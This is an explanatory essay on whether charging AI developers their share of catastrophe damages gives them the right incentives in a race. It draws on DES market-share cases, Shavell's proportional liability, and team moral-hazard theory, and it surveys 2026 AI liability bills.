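# Does Charging AI Developers for Their Share of Catastrophe Risk Give Them the Right Incentives in a Race?

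## Risk-share liability and the charge that would internalize a risk

Under risk-share liability, each AI developer pays a fraction of the damages from an AI catastrophe, based on its share of the market or of the risk. The idea draws on tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, and on the economics of pollution. The rule is meant to prevent disasters as well as compensate victims, because a developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to slow down or take more care. It is less clear whether charging by shares gives a developer the right incentive when several are racing and each fears losing its place.

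### Harm to others and its price

Economists call a cost external when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. An AI developer that trains a more powerful system a few months sooner collects the revenue and pays for engineers and electricity, but any catastrophe risk it adds falls mostly on everyone else. Internalizing that cost means making the developer bear it. The classic way to do this is a tax that the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in the early twentieth century. A Pigouvian charge equals the extra expected harm to others from one more unit of an activity, where expected harm is the probability of the harm times its size.

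Suppose three developers each carry out 10 units of activity, where a unit is, say, one large training run. Each unit adds one percentage point to the probability of a catastrophe that would do $900 billion of damage to outsiders. The 30 units create a 30% risk, so the expected harm is 0.30 × $900 billion = $270 billion. Each developer's average share, its fraction of total activity multiplied by total expected harm, is $90 billion. If one developer adds a unit while the other two add none, the risk rises to 31% and the expected harm to $279 billion. The developer's marginal contribution, the change in total expected harm when it does slightly more, is $9 billion per unit, so the Pigouvian charge is also $9 billion per unit.

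Suppose the extra unit would earn its developer a profit of 5 but impose a harm of 9 on others. Without a charge, the developer goes ahead and society loses 4. With a charge of 9, it holds back. The charge would not stop the developer if the unit earned 12. It would pay the 9 and go ahead, and by this measure it should, because the gain exceeds the harm.

Ten units at 9 each come to 90, which is also the average share. The two figures are equal because each unit in the example adds one point of risk, whatever the other developers do.

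### Strict liability and negligence

A government could collect the charge as a tax. Tort law works toward the same end through lawsuits. People and companies that must pay those they injure have to take account of how their actions affect others, as Logan Page (2019) explains in *Write This Down*, a study of market-share liability. The law has two main standards for liability. Under negligence, defendants are liable only if they took less care than the law requires, while strict liability makes them liable for harm they caused even if they were careful. In American product cases, Page notes, strict liability usually still requires the victim to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

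Negligence and strict liability treat the pace of development differently. Suppose reasonable testing cuts the risk of each training run from two percentage points to one. Under negligence, a developer that does the testing owes nothing if a catastrophe still happens, so the public bears the remaining 9 of expected harm per run and the developer has no legal reason to do fewer runs. A court could in principle find the pace itself careless, but it would then have to decide how much AI development is reasonable, which is hard to establish in a trial about one accident. Under strict liability, the developer bears the expected harm of every run, which is 9 if it tested and 18 if it did not.

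Ordinary strict liability would not require shares if investigators could trace every catastrophe to one developer and that developer could pay the damages. Each of the three developers would then face a 10% chance of owing 900, an expected cost of 90. But the evidence may not show whose system caused the damage, and the responsible company may own far less than 900. American courts have already faced the tracing problem in a series of lawsuits over a drug.

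### The DES cases

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic estrogen that American companies sold to pregnant women from 1947 to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it, and the Food and Drug Administration acted against its use in pregnancy that year. Between 200 and 300 companies had made or sold the same formula, and pharmacists often filled prescriptions from whatever stock they had. A plaintiff ordinarily has to prove that the particular defendant caused her injury, but by the time the daughters fell ill, most could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken.

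California had an older exception to that requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had fired carelessly toward a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. The court held both liable unless one could clear himself. Both hunters were in court, and each was equally likely to have caused the injury, but most of the 200 drug companies were absent, and any one of them was unlikely to have caused the harm.

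In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California therefore based liability on sales. Judith Sindell, who had developed a malignant bladder tumor, had sued eleven companies. The court held that if she brought into the case the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken, each would owe a part of the judgment equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question. One company had already done so by showing that it first made DES after Sindell's birth. The majority wanted each company's liability to approximate the harm its own products had caused. A company with 20% of sales pays 20% of every judgment, which is too much when another company made the pills and too little when it made them itself. Over thousands of cases, these errors roughly cancel. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company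 could have to pay even though it had more likely than not played no part in the plaintiff's injury. He was right about individual cases, since the majority's rule matches liability to harm only across many of them.

Four years later the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *Collins v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1984), declined to follow California, mostly for practical reasons. The companies' evidence showed that at least 120 firms had marketed DES in the 25-milligram size the plaintiff's mother took, and the judges thought it close to impossible to reconstruct the market fairly. They based liability on contribution to the risk instead. A plaintiff could sue a single company and recover everything from it, though that company could bring others into the case. If there were several defendants, a jury would divide the damages after weighing factors such as whether each company had tested the drug, warned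 of the dangers or tried to reduce them, whether it had led or followed in marketing, and how large its market share was. A company could still escape liability by showing that its pills could not have reached the mother. Unlike a division by sales alone, the Wisconsin rule lets a careful company pay less than a careless one of the same size, but it leaves a great deal to each jury's judgment.

That last feature worried the New York Court of Appeals in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989), when nearly 500 similar suits were pending in the state. The court based liability on each company's share of the national market, so that it would correspond to the risk the company had created for the public at large. It accepted that these shares might not match the injuries each company had caused in New York. Unlike the California and Wisconsin courts, it held that a company that had sold DES for use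 in pregnancy owed its share even if it could prove that the plaintiff's mother had taken another firm's pill. Only a company that had never been in the market for DES in pregnancy could escape liability. The majority reasoned that letting a firm off because its pill happened to have a recognizable shape would be a windfall, since the shape made the firm no less culpable for selling the drug. Liability was also "several only," meaning that each company owed no more than its own share, even if others had gone out of business and the victim received less than her full damages.

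*Hymowitz* is the closest precedent for risk-share liability among AI developers, because it made defendants pay whether or not they had caused the harm. On the same principle, an AI developer would owe its share of the damages from a catastrophe even after investigators had traced it to a rival. The analogy is limited because DES caused many separate injuries, so the California court could count on errors canceling out across cases, whereas an AI catastrophe might happen only once. Any averaging therefore has to be done beforehand, over what might happen, and the rule has to be judged by its effect on developers' decisions.

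### Three ways to set a share

Under proportional liability, a defendant pays the damages multiplied by the probability that it caused the harm. If a catastrophe occurs in the example and nobody can tell whose system caused it, each developer has a one-in-three probability of being responsible and owes 300. Before the event, when the chance of a catastrophe is 30%, each developer's expected payment is 0.30 × 300 = 90. The law-and-economics scholar Steven Shavell proved that, under certain assumptions, this kind of liability gives firms the correct incentive.

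A developer's share of the probability of having caused a catastrophe can differ from its market share. Suppose one developer makes its work safer, so that each of its 10 units adds half a point of risk instead of a full point. Total risk falls to 25 points, of which this developer accounts for 5, so the probability that it caused a given catastrophe is 20% and it would owe 180. A rule based on activity or sales would charge it 300, because its share of activity is still one third. Sales worked reasonably well as a measure for DES because the pills were chemically identical, but AI systems are not identical. Evidence can also change the probability. If logs recovered after the event made it 90% likely that one developer's system was responsible, that developer would owe 90% of the bill under proportional liability.

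A responsive share is recalculated from current activity, so it falls when the developer slows down. A fixed share depends on past or outside facts, such as revenue in some earlier year or an agreement to split the bill equally, so slowing down does not change it. If one of the three developers cuts its activity from 10 units to 5 while its rivals stay at 10, its responsive share drops from one third to 5/25, or 20%, while its fixed share stays at one third.

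Whether a developer's share is fixed or responsive can depend entirely on timing. By the 1980s the DES companies could not change their market shares, because the sales were long over. A manufacturer in 1950 that foresaw the later rulings could have lowered its future share by selling less. Similarly, a statute would create fixed shares if it used AI developers' market shares from the year before its enactment, and responsive shares if it measured their activity in the year of the catastrophe.

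### Paying before or after

Courts award damages after the harm. For a developer that can pay, a 30% chance of owing 300 has the same expected cost as a certain charge of 90 today, ignoring interest and risk aversion. This equivalence fails when damages exceed what the developer can pay, as they would in catastrophes on the scale at issue. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and notes that someone might use an AI system to spread a more destructive virus. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" when it cannot pay all the damages it owes. An article in Lawfare points out that such a firm's liability effectively stops at its ability to pay, so its incentive to take further precautions stops there too, and the victims bear the remaining losses.

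Limited assets can greatly weaken incentives. If each developer in the example has assets of only 150, it owes 300 after a catastrophe but pays 150, so its expected cost is 45, half of what it should be. Its next unit of activity raises the probability of losing those assets by one percentage point, which costs it 1.5, while the Pigouvian charge for that unit is 9. The developer therefore bears a sixth of the expected harm it adds, even under a rule that sets the shares exactly right. If the catastrophe left no working courts, the developer would pay nothing.

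A government can avoid this problem by charging developers for the expected cost while they are still solvent, either through a tax per unit of activity or through premiums on compulsory insurance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He would have courts make up for the missing liability by adding punitive damages in smaller cases, where developers can still pay. He also considers mandatory insurance. Under Friedman's shared residual liability, other developers would cover what the responsible one cannot pay. Charging in advance is difficult because someone has to estimate the risk of each unit of activity before anything has gone wrong, and there is no accident record for AI catastrophe on which to base the estimate.

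### What current AI bills propose

In October, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which set up a conflict over who would pay.

The most detailed proposals are two model bills for state legislatures, issued in July by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make developers of the most capable AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove a defect. Catastrophic harm includes 100 or more deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, and property damage above $1 billion within twelve months. The companion *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*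 would cover a wider range of harms, but only if the model is defective, and it lists testing, security and human control among the factors a court should examine.

Both bills use joint and several liability. A victim may collect the full damages from any one liable company, which may then seek contributions from the others according to how far each caused the harm. The first bill covers companies in the particular model's chain of development, and the second also covers those that distributed or deployed it. A rival that built a separate model owes nothing, so in the three-developer example, the developer whose model caused the catastrophe would owe 900 and the other two would owe zero. Competitors could still end up in the same chain, because the catastrophic-harm bill counts a model made by distillation (training on another model's outputs) as derived from the original. Even then, the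 bill divides the cost by contribution to the harm that occurred, not by market share.

The federal drafts of late 2026 are less settled. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI firms, which is a negligence-type standard (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The outline of the SAFE AI Act combines civil penalties with emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline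 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

Some state measures would instead reduce developers' liability. An Illinois bill supported by OpenAI would limit when people can sue developers over large-scale harm if the company did not act intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

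Neither of the Future of Life Institute's bills divides a catastrophe's cost among rival developers by market share or share of the risk, and neither do the federal drafts, as their sponsors and the press have described them. They concern what a company owes for its own models or its own lack of care.

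## The case for charging each developer its share of the risk

When investigators cannot tell who caused a harm, a court can make a suspect pay all of the damages, none of them, or a part. *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983 working paper; journal article 1985) analyzes how each approach would affect the suspect's behavior before the harm occurs. This analysis is the strongest argument for dividing liability by share of the risk. It uses the same standard as a Pigouvian charge, which is that a company should expect to pay as much as it adds to expected harm.

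### A loss with two possible causes

In Shavell's main example, an accident would cost 1,000. Natural causes alone would produce it with a probability of 10%, and a company that takes up a risky activity adds another 30 percentage points. The company might be a chemical plant discharging a carcinogen in a town where some people would get cancer anyway. The activity adds 0.30 × 1,000 = 300 to expected harm, so the company should go ahead only if the activity is worth more than 300 to it. Strict liability would give it that incentive if courts always knew what caused the accident.

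Suppose instead that the evidence is ambiguous for two thirds of the company's accidents and half of nature's. The chance of an ambiguous accident is then 25%, of which 20 points come from the company and 5 from nature, so the probability that the company caused any given one is 80%. American courts ordinarily award full damages if the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The company would therefore pay for every ambiguous accident, as well as for the 10 points of risk that courts can trace to it. Its expected liability is 0.35 × 1,000 = 350, which includes 50 for accidents that nature caused, so it would give up an activity worth 320 even though society would gain from it.

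With different evidence, the company pays too little under the same test. If only a fifth of the company's accidents are ambiguous but three quarters of nature's are, the company accounts for 6 of the 13.5 points of ambiguous risk, or 44%, so it escapes liability in all those cases. It pays only for the 24 points that courts can trace to it. Its expected liability is 240, so it would go ahead with an activity worth 260 even though the expected harm is 300.

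Under proportional liability, the company would owe 800 after an ambiguous accident in the first case, and its expected payment would be 0.25 × 800 + 0.10 × 1,000 = 300. In the second case it would owe 444, and its expected payment would be 0.135 × 444 + 0.24 × 1,000, which again comes to 300. A little algebra shows why. Let p be the probability that the company causes an accident, n the probability that nature does, a and b the fractions of their accidents that are ambiguous, and L the loss. The probability that the company caused an ambiguous accident is c = pa / (pa + nb), and its expected liability is

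p(1 − a)L + (pa + nb)cL = p(1 − a)L + paL = pL.

Both a and b drop out, so the company expects to pay for the harm it causes, however good or bad the evidence is.

The more-likely-than-not test can also distort precautions. In one of Shavell's examples, nature's risk is 30% and the company can cut its own from 10% to 8%. Either way, the company is below the 50% line in ambiguous cases, so it isn't liable for them. Half of its accidents are ambiguous, so it saves only 10 by preventing 20 of harm. In another example, a precaution cuts the company's risk from 30% to 6% and moves it from above the 50% line to below it. The company saves 330 by preventing 240 of harm, so it might spend too much on the precaution. Under proportional liability, the saving equals the harm prevented in both examples.

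### Several companies that might have caused it

Shavell then replaced nature with a second company. Company A creates a 30% risk and company B a 10% risk, with the same ambiguity as in the first case. Under the more-likely-than-not test, A pays for every ambiguous accident, including those B causes. A's expected liability is 350, while B's is 50, half the expected harm it causes. B, riding "on the coattails of A" in Shavell's phrase, might therefore carry on an activity that is worth only 75 to it but causes expected harm of 100.

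The test works even worse when no company reaches 50%. Each of the three equal AI developers in the running example has a one-in-three probability of having caused an untraceable catastrophe, so none would ever pay for one. If half of all catastrophes were untraceable, each developer would expect to pay 45 instead of 90. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 2000), a survey of the economics of causation, calls this problem by its standard name, "recurring misses", and gives the example of a manufacturer with 40% of a market that escapes liability every time. The test also rewards poor record-keeping, since three developers that kept no logs could expect to pay nothing.

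Proportional liability removes that reward. Each developer owes 900 for a catastrophe that investigators trace to it and 300 for one they cannot trace to anyone. If a developer's logs would always show whether it caused the catastrophe, it has a 10% chance of owing 900. If nobody keeps logs, it has a 30% chance of owing 300. Its expected cost is 90 in both cases.

The rule also charges a developer the right amount for going faster. If one developer increases its activity from 10 units to 11, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 31% and the developer's share of the risk rises to 11/31. Its expected payment is 0.31 × 900 × 11/31 = 99, which is 9 more than before and equal to the Pigouvian charge.

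Courts nevertheless prefer the more-likely-than-not test, and not only out of habit. Ben-Shahar summarizes an argument by David Kaye, who in 1982 compared the errors courts would make under each rule. If the harm is $100 and there is a 40% chance that the defendant caused it, letting the defendant off produces an expected error of $40. Charging it $40 produces an expected error of $48, because there is a 60% chance of overcharging an innocent defendant by $40 and a 40% chance of undercharging a guilty one by $60. Shavell objected that people care more about accidents and compensation than about the size of courts' errors, and that Kaye's standard would excuse every maker of a carcinogen as long as none of them reached a 50% probability of having caused the harm. He conceded that proportional liability would bring more lawsuits, more defendants per suit and more to dispute at trial, and that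 it can seem unfair to charge a party for something it probably did not do. But legal fees are minor in a catastrophe costing $900 billion, and unfairness to large companies in a civil case matters less than leaving all of them without a reason to be careful.

### The theorem and what a race does to its assumptions

Shavell proved that, with several companies, strict liability with proportional damages leads each one to take up its activity exactly when the benefit exceeds the harm it adds, and to take precautions exactly when they cost less than the harm they prevent. This holds whether the companies act separately or together. In his footnotes, he extended the single-company version to a company that chooses how much of the activity to do. If z units of activity are worth v(z) and cause expected harm of zpL, the company stops where the value of one more unit, v′(z), equals pL. Expected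 harm in that version is proportional to activity, so the theorem does not cover joint harm that grows faster than activity.

The theorem requires that companies care only about expected wealth and, in effect, that they can pay what they owe. It also depends on three other assumptions that are reasonable for a drug or a chemical plant but harder to defend for developers in a race.

One assumption is that every accident has exactly one party without which it would not have happened. (Shavell argued in footnotes that his results still hold when several causes would each have been sufficient.) Suppose an attacker uses one company's model to find a weakness in a power grid and another company's model to write the code that exploits it, and could not have done both with either model alone. Each company is then a necessary cause, so the probability that it caused the blackout is 100% for both.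 Charging each company the damages multiplied by its probability would collect the full amount twice. A court would need another rule for dividing the damages, and the theorem does not provide one. Such cases may become more common as companies build on each other's models and their AI agents deal with one another.

Shavell also assumed that each party's risk depends only on its own conduct. In the example with companies A and B, B's risk is 10% whether or not A is active. But a developer that speeds up may lead its rivals to cut their testing short. The rivals would pay for the extra risk of their own systems, while the developer that set the pace would pay only for its own. Safety research can instead lower rivals' risk. If one of the three developers discovered a technique that halved the risk of everyone's training runs, total expected harm would fall by 135, but that developer's expected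 liability would fall by only 45. Ben-Shahar notes that Richard Delgado and Susan Rose-Ackerman both saw this weakness in proportional liability, and suggested that it might be better to place full liability on whichever company is best able to do the research. Ordinary strict liability with perfect tracing would not solve the problem either, because the discoverer would still save only 45. But the three developers together would save the full 135, so they would have a reason to pay for the research jointly.

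Finally, Shavell assumed that the court can determine the probability that each party caused an ambiguous accident. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for anyone to establish liability properly after a harm. Pelled, in *All-or-Nothing, or Something*, finds that proportional liability is the better rule when the parties and the court are equally uncertain, but only sometimes when one party knows more than the others. A developer knows much more than a court about how carefully it tested a model. If the court cannot tell the careful developer from the careless ones and charges each of them a third, the careful one gains little from having been careful.

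### Which catastrophes would be untraceable

In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), the law professor Anat Lior proposes applying market-share liability to AI when it is unclear which company is responsible. She points out that a few very large companies dominate the industry, that their systems rest on similar methods, and that some injuries will appear only years later, as they did with DES. Her examples of delayed harm include AI-assisted gene editing and some uses of facial recognition. She also argues that companies that learn from each other's products and work to the same safety standards all bear some moral responsibility when a flawed product reaches the market. She expects the rule to encourage companies to document and track their products. It would at least stop rewarding them for being hard to trace. But as the calculation with the logs shows, keeping records does not lower the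 expected bill of a developer that must pay in proportion to the probabilities. Courts would have to give developers another reason to keep records, for example by charging more to companies whose records are missing.

Weil's work on tort law and AI, however, suggests less need for proportional liability. He expects that many AI harms, unlike the diffuse effects of greenhouse gases, will be traceable to a specific system that specific companies trained and deployed. In those cases the responsible company can pay for the whole harm instead of a share. If investigators could trace 90% of catastrophes, ordinary strict liability would charge each of the three developers 81 of the 90 it should pay, and proportional liability would be needed only for the remaining 9.

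Investigators may know very well whose AI system caused a harm even if they can't explain why the system did it. People often call AI systems black boxes because their behavior is hard to explain, and the phrase makes it easy to overestimate how many harms will be untraceable. Lior herself told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances without examining the data inside. Axios also reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general, who evidently knew which developer to ask, had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

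Tracing is most likely to fail when the harmful act takes place far from the developer's computers. If a terrorist group released an engineered virus, investigators might recover the virus but not the conversations in which an AI model had helped to design it. A group that had downloaded the model and run it on its own machines would have left no logs with any company. Tracing could also fail if the harm took a decade to appear, or if the catastrophe destroyed the records. In all these cases, one system may have done the damage, but no one could identify it. Shavell analyzed this situation. A financial crash that grew out of trades among many companies' agents would be hard to trace even with better evidence, because the agents might have caused it together.

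The Future of Life Institute's catastrophic-harm bill would address part of this problem. A developer that releases a model's weights, the files others need to run it, would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes that the model or its descendants cause within five years. But victims would still have to show which model caused the harm, so the victims of the engineered virus could not hold anyone liable under the bill.

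A rule limited to such gaps would be narrower than the New York rule for DES, which made a company pay even if evidence showed that another firm had made the pill. Under Shavell's version, a developer pays nothing when investigators have traced the catastrophe to a rival. For three equal developers, the expected payment is 90 under both rules. But the New York rule relies on estimated shares for every catastrophe, while Shavell's version needs them only when investigators can't trace the cause.

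### Why sales are a poor measure of risk

Most courts would not reach these questions, because they apply market-share liability only to "fungible" products. Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, found that courts had never clearly explained what the word means. It can mean that buyers can use one maker's product in place of another's, that nobody can tell the products apart, or that all of them are equally dangerous. Rostron argues that only equal danger is essential to the rule. DES met that condition. Rose-Ackerman (1990), quoted by Rostron, wrote that pills may differ in color but carry the same risk if their formula is the same.

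Courts have applied the requirement unevenly. One allowed a market-share claim over a gasoline additive that made up from 2% to 15% of a gallon, while another refused a claim over benzene because the benzene content varied between zero and 5%. The New York Court of Appeals, which went further than any other court for DES victims, refused in 2001 to extend the rule to handguns because neither the guns nor their makers' conduct was uniform, according to LexPlug's *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp*. By Rostron's count, the highest courts of five states had rejected market-share liability for any product at all. An Alabama statute quoted in Reed Smith's *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability* requires plaintiffs to prove whose product injured them.

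AI models would probably fail the test, and rightly, because similar models can carry different risks. The similarities Lior describes may make two chatbots interchangeable for someone drafting a letter, but one company may have spent months testing its model for dangerous abilities and the other a week. Sales can also be no measure of the risk, because a developer that is still testing its most dangerous model in private has not sold any of it.

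Shavell showed in a footnote how dividing liability by market share weakens firms' incentive to take care. Suppose two firms each have half the market and each cause $50,000 of losses that can't be traced to either one. Each pays half the total, or $50,000. If one firm makes its product safer and halves the losses it causes, the total falls to $75,000 and each firm pays $37,500. The safer firm has prevented $25,000 of harm but saves only $12,500, while its competitor saves the other $12,500 without doing anything. The firm will therefore not make the improvement if it costs more than $12,500.

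The incentive gets weaker as the number of firms grows. If one of the three AI developers halves the risk of each of its training runs, total expected harm falls from 270 to 225. With equal sales, each developer then pays 75. The developer that halved its risk has reduced expected harm by 45, but its own payment falls by only 15.

Ordinary strict liability can reward care more, even with imperfect tracing. If investigators trace half of all catastrophes, the careful developer saves half of the 45, or 22.5. In this example, ordinary liability rewards care more than sales shares do whenever investigators trace more than one catastrophe in three. But it slows development less, because an extra training run costs the developer only 4.5 at the same tracing rate, compared with 9 under sales shares. Mungan, in *Market Share Liability versus (Random) Strict Liability*, similarly finds in a more general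 model that market-share liability reduces production more, but that strict liability gives firms at least as good an incentive to take precautions unless courts rarely hold the responsible firm liable. A government choosing between the two rules would therefore have to decide whether it worries more about the pace of AI development or about carelessness.

Shavell's remedy was to weight each firm's sales by the riskiness of its product. If two firms have equal sales and one firm's product is twice as dangerous, that firm pays two thirds. In general, a firm with market share s and risk per unit r pays rs divided by the sum of rs over all firms. In the footnote example, the firm that halves its losses causes a third of the remaining $75,000, so it would pay $25,000 and save the full $25,000 of losses it prevented. The careful AI developer would likewise pay 45 instead of 75. The objection about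 care therefore applies to using sales as the measure, not to the principle of charging by share of the risk.

Charging each developer its share still requires estimating how much of the risk each one created. Rostron suggests several methods that courts could use for products that are not equally dangerous: test data for vaccines, expert judgment for asbestos brake pads, and, for guns, the record of injuries traced to particular makers, which could be used to divide the cost of untraced injuries. Few courts have been willing to try, but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin soon afterward drew on his analysis when it let a victim of childhood lead poisoning go to trial against the makers of lead pigment, even though paints with more lead do more harm.

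Courts could use a rough equivalent of each method for AI, such as safety evaluations, panels of experts, or the number of smaller incidents traced to each developer. The incident count is the most objective of these but also the easiest to misread, because the developer with the fewest small accidents is not necessarily the least likely to cause a very large one. A company that expected courts to count incidents would have a reason to prevent minor, visible failures first, which could reduce its share of the bill without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

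## The case for charging each developer the harm it adds

Shavell's theorem does not cover the case when each training run also makes other developers' runs more dangerous. In that case, a developer that pays its share of the damages pays for less harm than it adds. Economists have proposed charging each developer for all the harm it adds, but the developers together would then pay more than the catastrophe costs.

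### Two firms and a landfill

*Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) describes two firms, Row and Column, that dump hazardous waste at the same landfill. The waste may leak and require a cleanup. Each extra load adds more to the expected damage than the load before it. Under strict liability, the two firms split the whole cost in proportion to the waste each has dumped.

Suppose Row dumps the amount that is best for society, and Column considers dumping more. That would raise the total bill and Column's share of it. But it would also raise Row's bill, although Row dumped nothing extra, and Column has no reason to care about that part of the cost. Row has the same incentive, so both firms dump too much. Kornhauser and Revesz, who had analyzed such rules at length in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989), note that joint and several liability does not help as long as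 both firms can pay, because a firm that has paid the whole bill recovers the other's share.

If every load did the same damage, Row's bill would not change when Column dumped more, because Row would pay a smaller share of a larger total. In the AI example so far, each unit of activity has likewise added the same amount of risk, one percentage point.

### The price of one more unit

Let x be a developer's own activity, X the activity of all developers, and s = x/X its responsive share. P(X) is the probability of a catastrophe and D is the damage. The developer's expected payment is

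(x/X) × P(X) × D.

One more unit raises this payment in two ways. It increases the developer's share by 1/X − x/X², which equals (1 − s)/X, and the developer pays that larger share of the existing risk P. It also increases the risk itself by P′, the marginal risk, and the developer pays the fraction s of that increase. Adding the two effects gives the cost of one more unit:

D × [(1 − s)P/X + sP′].

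P/X is the average risk per unit of activity, so the developer pays a weighted mix of average and marginal harm. The Pigouvian charge is the marginal harm alone, DP′. The two charges are equal only if one developer does everything (s = 1) or if average and marginal risk are equal (P/X = P′). The second condition holds at every level of activity only when risk is proportional to activity.

Suppose now that P = X²/3000. (This works up to 54 units, beyond which a catastrophe is certain.) The developers' 30 units still create a 30% risk, but the next unit adds two percentage points instead of one. With damage of 900, in billions of dollars, the Pigouvian charge is 0.02 × 900 = 18. Each of the three equal developers would pay only

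900 × (2/3 × 0.01 + 1/3 × 0.02) = 12.

The other 6 falls on its two rivals, whose expected bills rise by 3 each.

The gap is wider for small developers. One with 20 of the 30 units would pay 15 for its next unit, while one with 5 would pay 10.5, although each would add 18 of expected harm. A small company trying to catch up would therefore have the weakest reason to hold back. The gap also widens if risk accelerates faster. If risk grew with the cube of activity and were still 30% at 30 units, the correct charge for the next unit would be 27, but three equal developers would each pay 15. If risk grew more slowly than activity, they would pay too much.

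How much extra activity this produces depends on what the activity is worth to developers. Suppose the value of another unit to each developer starts at 36 and falls by 1.8 with every unit it does. At 10 units each, another unit is worth 18, which equals the harm it adds, so they should stop there. Under liability by share, each developer does 12 units, at which point another unit is worth 14.4 and costs it 14.4. This raises the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 43%. The six extra units are worth about 97 to the developers and add about 119 to expected harm, so society loses 22.

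That loss is small beside the damage the rule prevents. With no liability, each developer would continue to 20 units, the point at which one more is worth nothing to it, and a catastrophe would be certain. The value of the activity minus the expected harm would be 180, compared with 518 under liability by share and 540 at best. These figures are invented and leave out any prize for leading, but they show that a charge two thirds of the right size can bring most of the benefit of the full charge.

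Shares can distort decisions about care in the same way. Guttel and Leshem (2014), in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, consider two manufacturers that each supply one part of a product. Each part has a two-thirds chance of being defective, or one third if its maker takes care. An accident costs 90 and happens only when both parts are defective, so the expected harm is 40 if neither maker takes care and 20 if one does. Care costs 16, so one of them should take it. But if a court divides damages according to how likely each part was to be defective, taking care lowers a maker's expected damages from 20 to 6.7. That saves 13.3, less than the cost of care, so neither maker takes it.

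Guttel and Leshem find the opposite problem when one defective part is enough to cause an accident. One maker's care cuts expected harm only from 80 to 70, but it also shifts some liability to the other maker, so the careful maker saves 16.7. Both take care, and together they spend 32 to prevent 30 of harm.

### Charging for the harm added

According to Kornhauser and Revesz, *Joint liability in torts* (Miceli and Segerson, 1991) proposes making each party liable for the marginal damage it causes. This is a Pigouvian charge collected through the courts.

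In the AI example, a court or regulator could compare the expected harm with and without each developer. Thirty units cause expected harm of 270, while twenty would cause 900 × 400/3000 = 120, so each developer adds 150. If a developer has to pay that difference, its bill rises by 18 per unit as it starts to expand, which matches the harm it adds. It also has the right incentive when deciding whether to enter or leave the market, since it will stay only if its ten units are worth more than 150 to it. Under liability by share it would pay 90, so it might stay even if its activity was worth only 100, less than the harm it adds.

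But three payments of 150 come to 450, and the expected harm is only 270. If the developers paid after a catastrophe instead of in advance, each would need to pay 500 to keep its expected payment at 150, because the chance of having to pay is 30%. Together they would owe 1,500 for damage of 900.

The excess comes from counting some of the risk twice. Each developer working alone would create a risk of 3.3%, so the three would create 10 percentage points of risk if their risks were only added together. The other 20 points come from their combined activity, with 6.7 points for each pair. If either developer in a pair stopped work, that pair's 6.7 points would disappear, so a rule that charges each developer for the harm it adds must charge both for the full 6.7 points. Liability by share charges each for half, although either could prevent all of it.

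A more sophisticated way of dividing the damages does not solve this problem. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, favor the Shapley value when several parties have been negligent. This method averages the harm a party adds across the combinations of other parties that could have been involved. In the example, a developer adds 30 if it is alone, 90 if it joins one other and 150 if it joins two. The average is 90, the same as its share by activity. The Shapley value can work under negligence, but under strict liability it would leave each developer paying 12 for a unit that adds 18 in harm.

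### Why the payments exceed the damage

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analyzed the same problem in teams of workers. Suppose an employer can see how much a team produces but not how hard each member works, and the members divide everything they produce. If three members share equally, each keeps only a third of what their own extra effort brings in, so all of them work too little. Holmstrom concluded that the remedy requires someone outside the team who can run a payment scheme in which the members' total pay does not always equal the value of what they produce.

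Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, proves that team members who can divide only what they produce cannot all have the right incentive to work. For a member to choose the right effort, his pay has to rise by a dollar whenever his work raises output by a dollar. With three members, their combined pay would have to rise by three dollars for each extra dollar of output. This short argument covers only smooth sharing rules, and Border supplies a longer one for the rest. If output falls slightly, nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay has to fall by enough to have deterred that person. The total cut is then larger than the loss of output.

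AI developers divide a loss. Each should bear 18 when it adds a unit, but under a rule based only on total harm, the charge cannot depend on which developer added it. All three would have to pay 18, or 54 altogether, for 18 of extra harm. Tort law normally rules that out, because victims usually cannot recover more than their damages, however many defendants are liable (Golding 1982, *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*).

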